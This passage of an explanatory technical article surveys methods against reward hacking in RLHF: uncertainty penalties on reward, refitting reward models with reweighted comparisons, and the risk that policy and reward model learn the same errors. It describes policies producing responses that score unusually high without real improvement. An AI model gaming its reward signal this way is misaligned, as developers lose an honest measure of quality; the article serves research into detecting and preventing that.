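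Using the differences between paired responses would solve this. An analysis in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does so, and computes how many standard deviations a response's *advantage* is from zero. The advantage is the response's score minus the average for the same prompt, and its sign determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. When the number of standard deviations is small, a modest error in the reward weights could reverse the sign.

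### How large the penalty should be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the size of the penalty instead of tuning it. If a response's reward is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², they replace its score with

μ − σ²/(2β),

where β is again the strength of the penalty on word probabilities. For σ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the deduction is 1.25 points. If the estimate of σ is half its true value, the deduction is four times too small, so accurate uncertainty matters a great deal.

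Their general formula, −β ln E[e^(−r/β)], also covers rewards that aren't Gaussian. With several reward models, it approaches the average score as β becomes very large and the lowest score as β becomes very small, both of which are common ways to combine reward models. Suppose eight models score a response 1 and two score it 0. With β = 0.1, the general formula gives 0.16. The Gaussian version gives −0.09, which is too pessimistic because it is lower than any of the ten scores.

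*RewardUQ* (2026) tests the accuracy of such uncertainty estimates, comparing ensembles with methods that estimate uncertainty in the reward model's last layer. It finds that the size of the underlying model and its starting weights matter most, and recommends starting from a model already tuned for judging responses. This fits the pattern in other applications of covariance tests, where the features often matter more than the formula. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) ranks test responses by estimated uncertainty and measures the reward model's error on the half that appears most certain.

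### Refitting the reward model as the policy moves

Penalties keep the policy near the old data. Another option is to make the reward model more accurate where the policy is going. Ackermann and colleagues do this without collecting new responses or human choices. They refit the reward model on the old comparisons and give each pair the weight

(π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x)) / (π_SFT(y₁|x) · π_SFT(y₂|x)),

where π is the current policy and y₁ and y₂ are the responses to prompt x. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the first response and half as likely to write the second, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. With enough data, and if the weights stay below a fixed limit, the refitted model approaches the best one available for the current policy.

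The error bound is proportional to the largest weight, which can be enormous for long responses. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, which makes them almost equal. A pair that has become a million times less likely still has about 98.6% of the weight of a pair whose likelihood hasn't changed.

They refit the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and make the latest policy the new reference for the penalty on word probabilities. For Reddit summaries, they scored the results with a separate, larger reward model. A small Pythia model's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after two refits, compared with 62.9% after ordinary training. For a Qwen chatbot, the rate rose from 66.1% to 69.5%.

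It is unclear how much of this comes from the reweighting. In a separate run on the summaries, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time and the full method won 71.7%. Moving only the reference policy and keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. Reweighting may not explain the rest, because these comparisons used a single random seed and the weights were nearly equal.

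Reweighting also can't provide information about responses missing from the old comparisons. When MOP or an elliptical score rises, the most direct solution is to ask people to compare some of the new responses, which would also distinguish real improvements from hacks. The mean and covariance should then include the new comparisons, or the detector will keep flagging responses that the reward model has learned to score.

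Because human labels are expensive, some methods adapt the reward model without them. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model's last layer using the policy's own responses, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations. However, if the policy and reward model learn from the same responses, they may develop the same errors. Wang and colleagues warn of this, and *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) points out that when developers repeat RLHF, the policy generates the reward model's next training data. The number of outliers could then fall only because the reference data have moved along with the policy. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends checking the policy with independent tests and looking for responses that score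 unusually high but do poorly on those tests.
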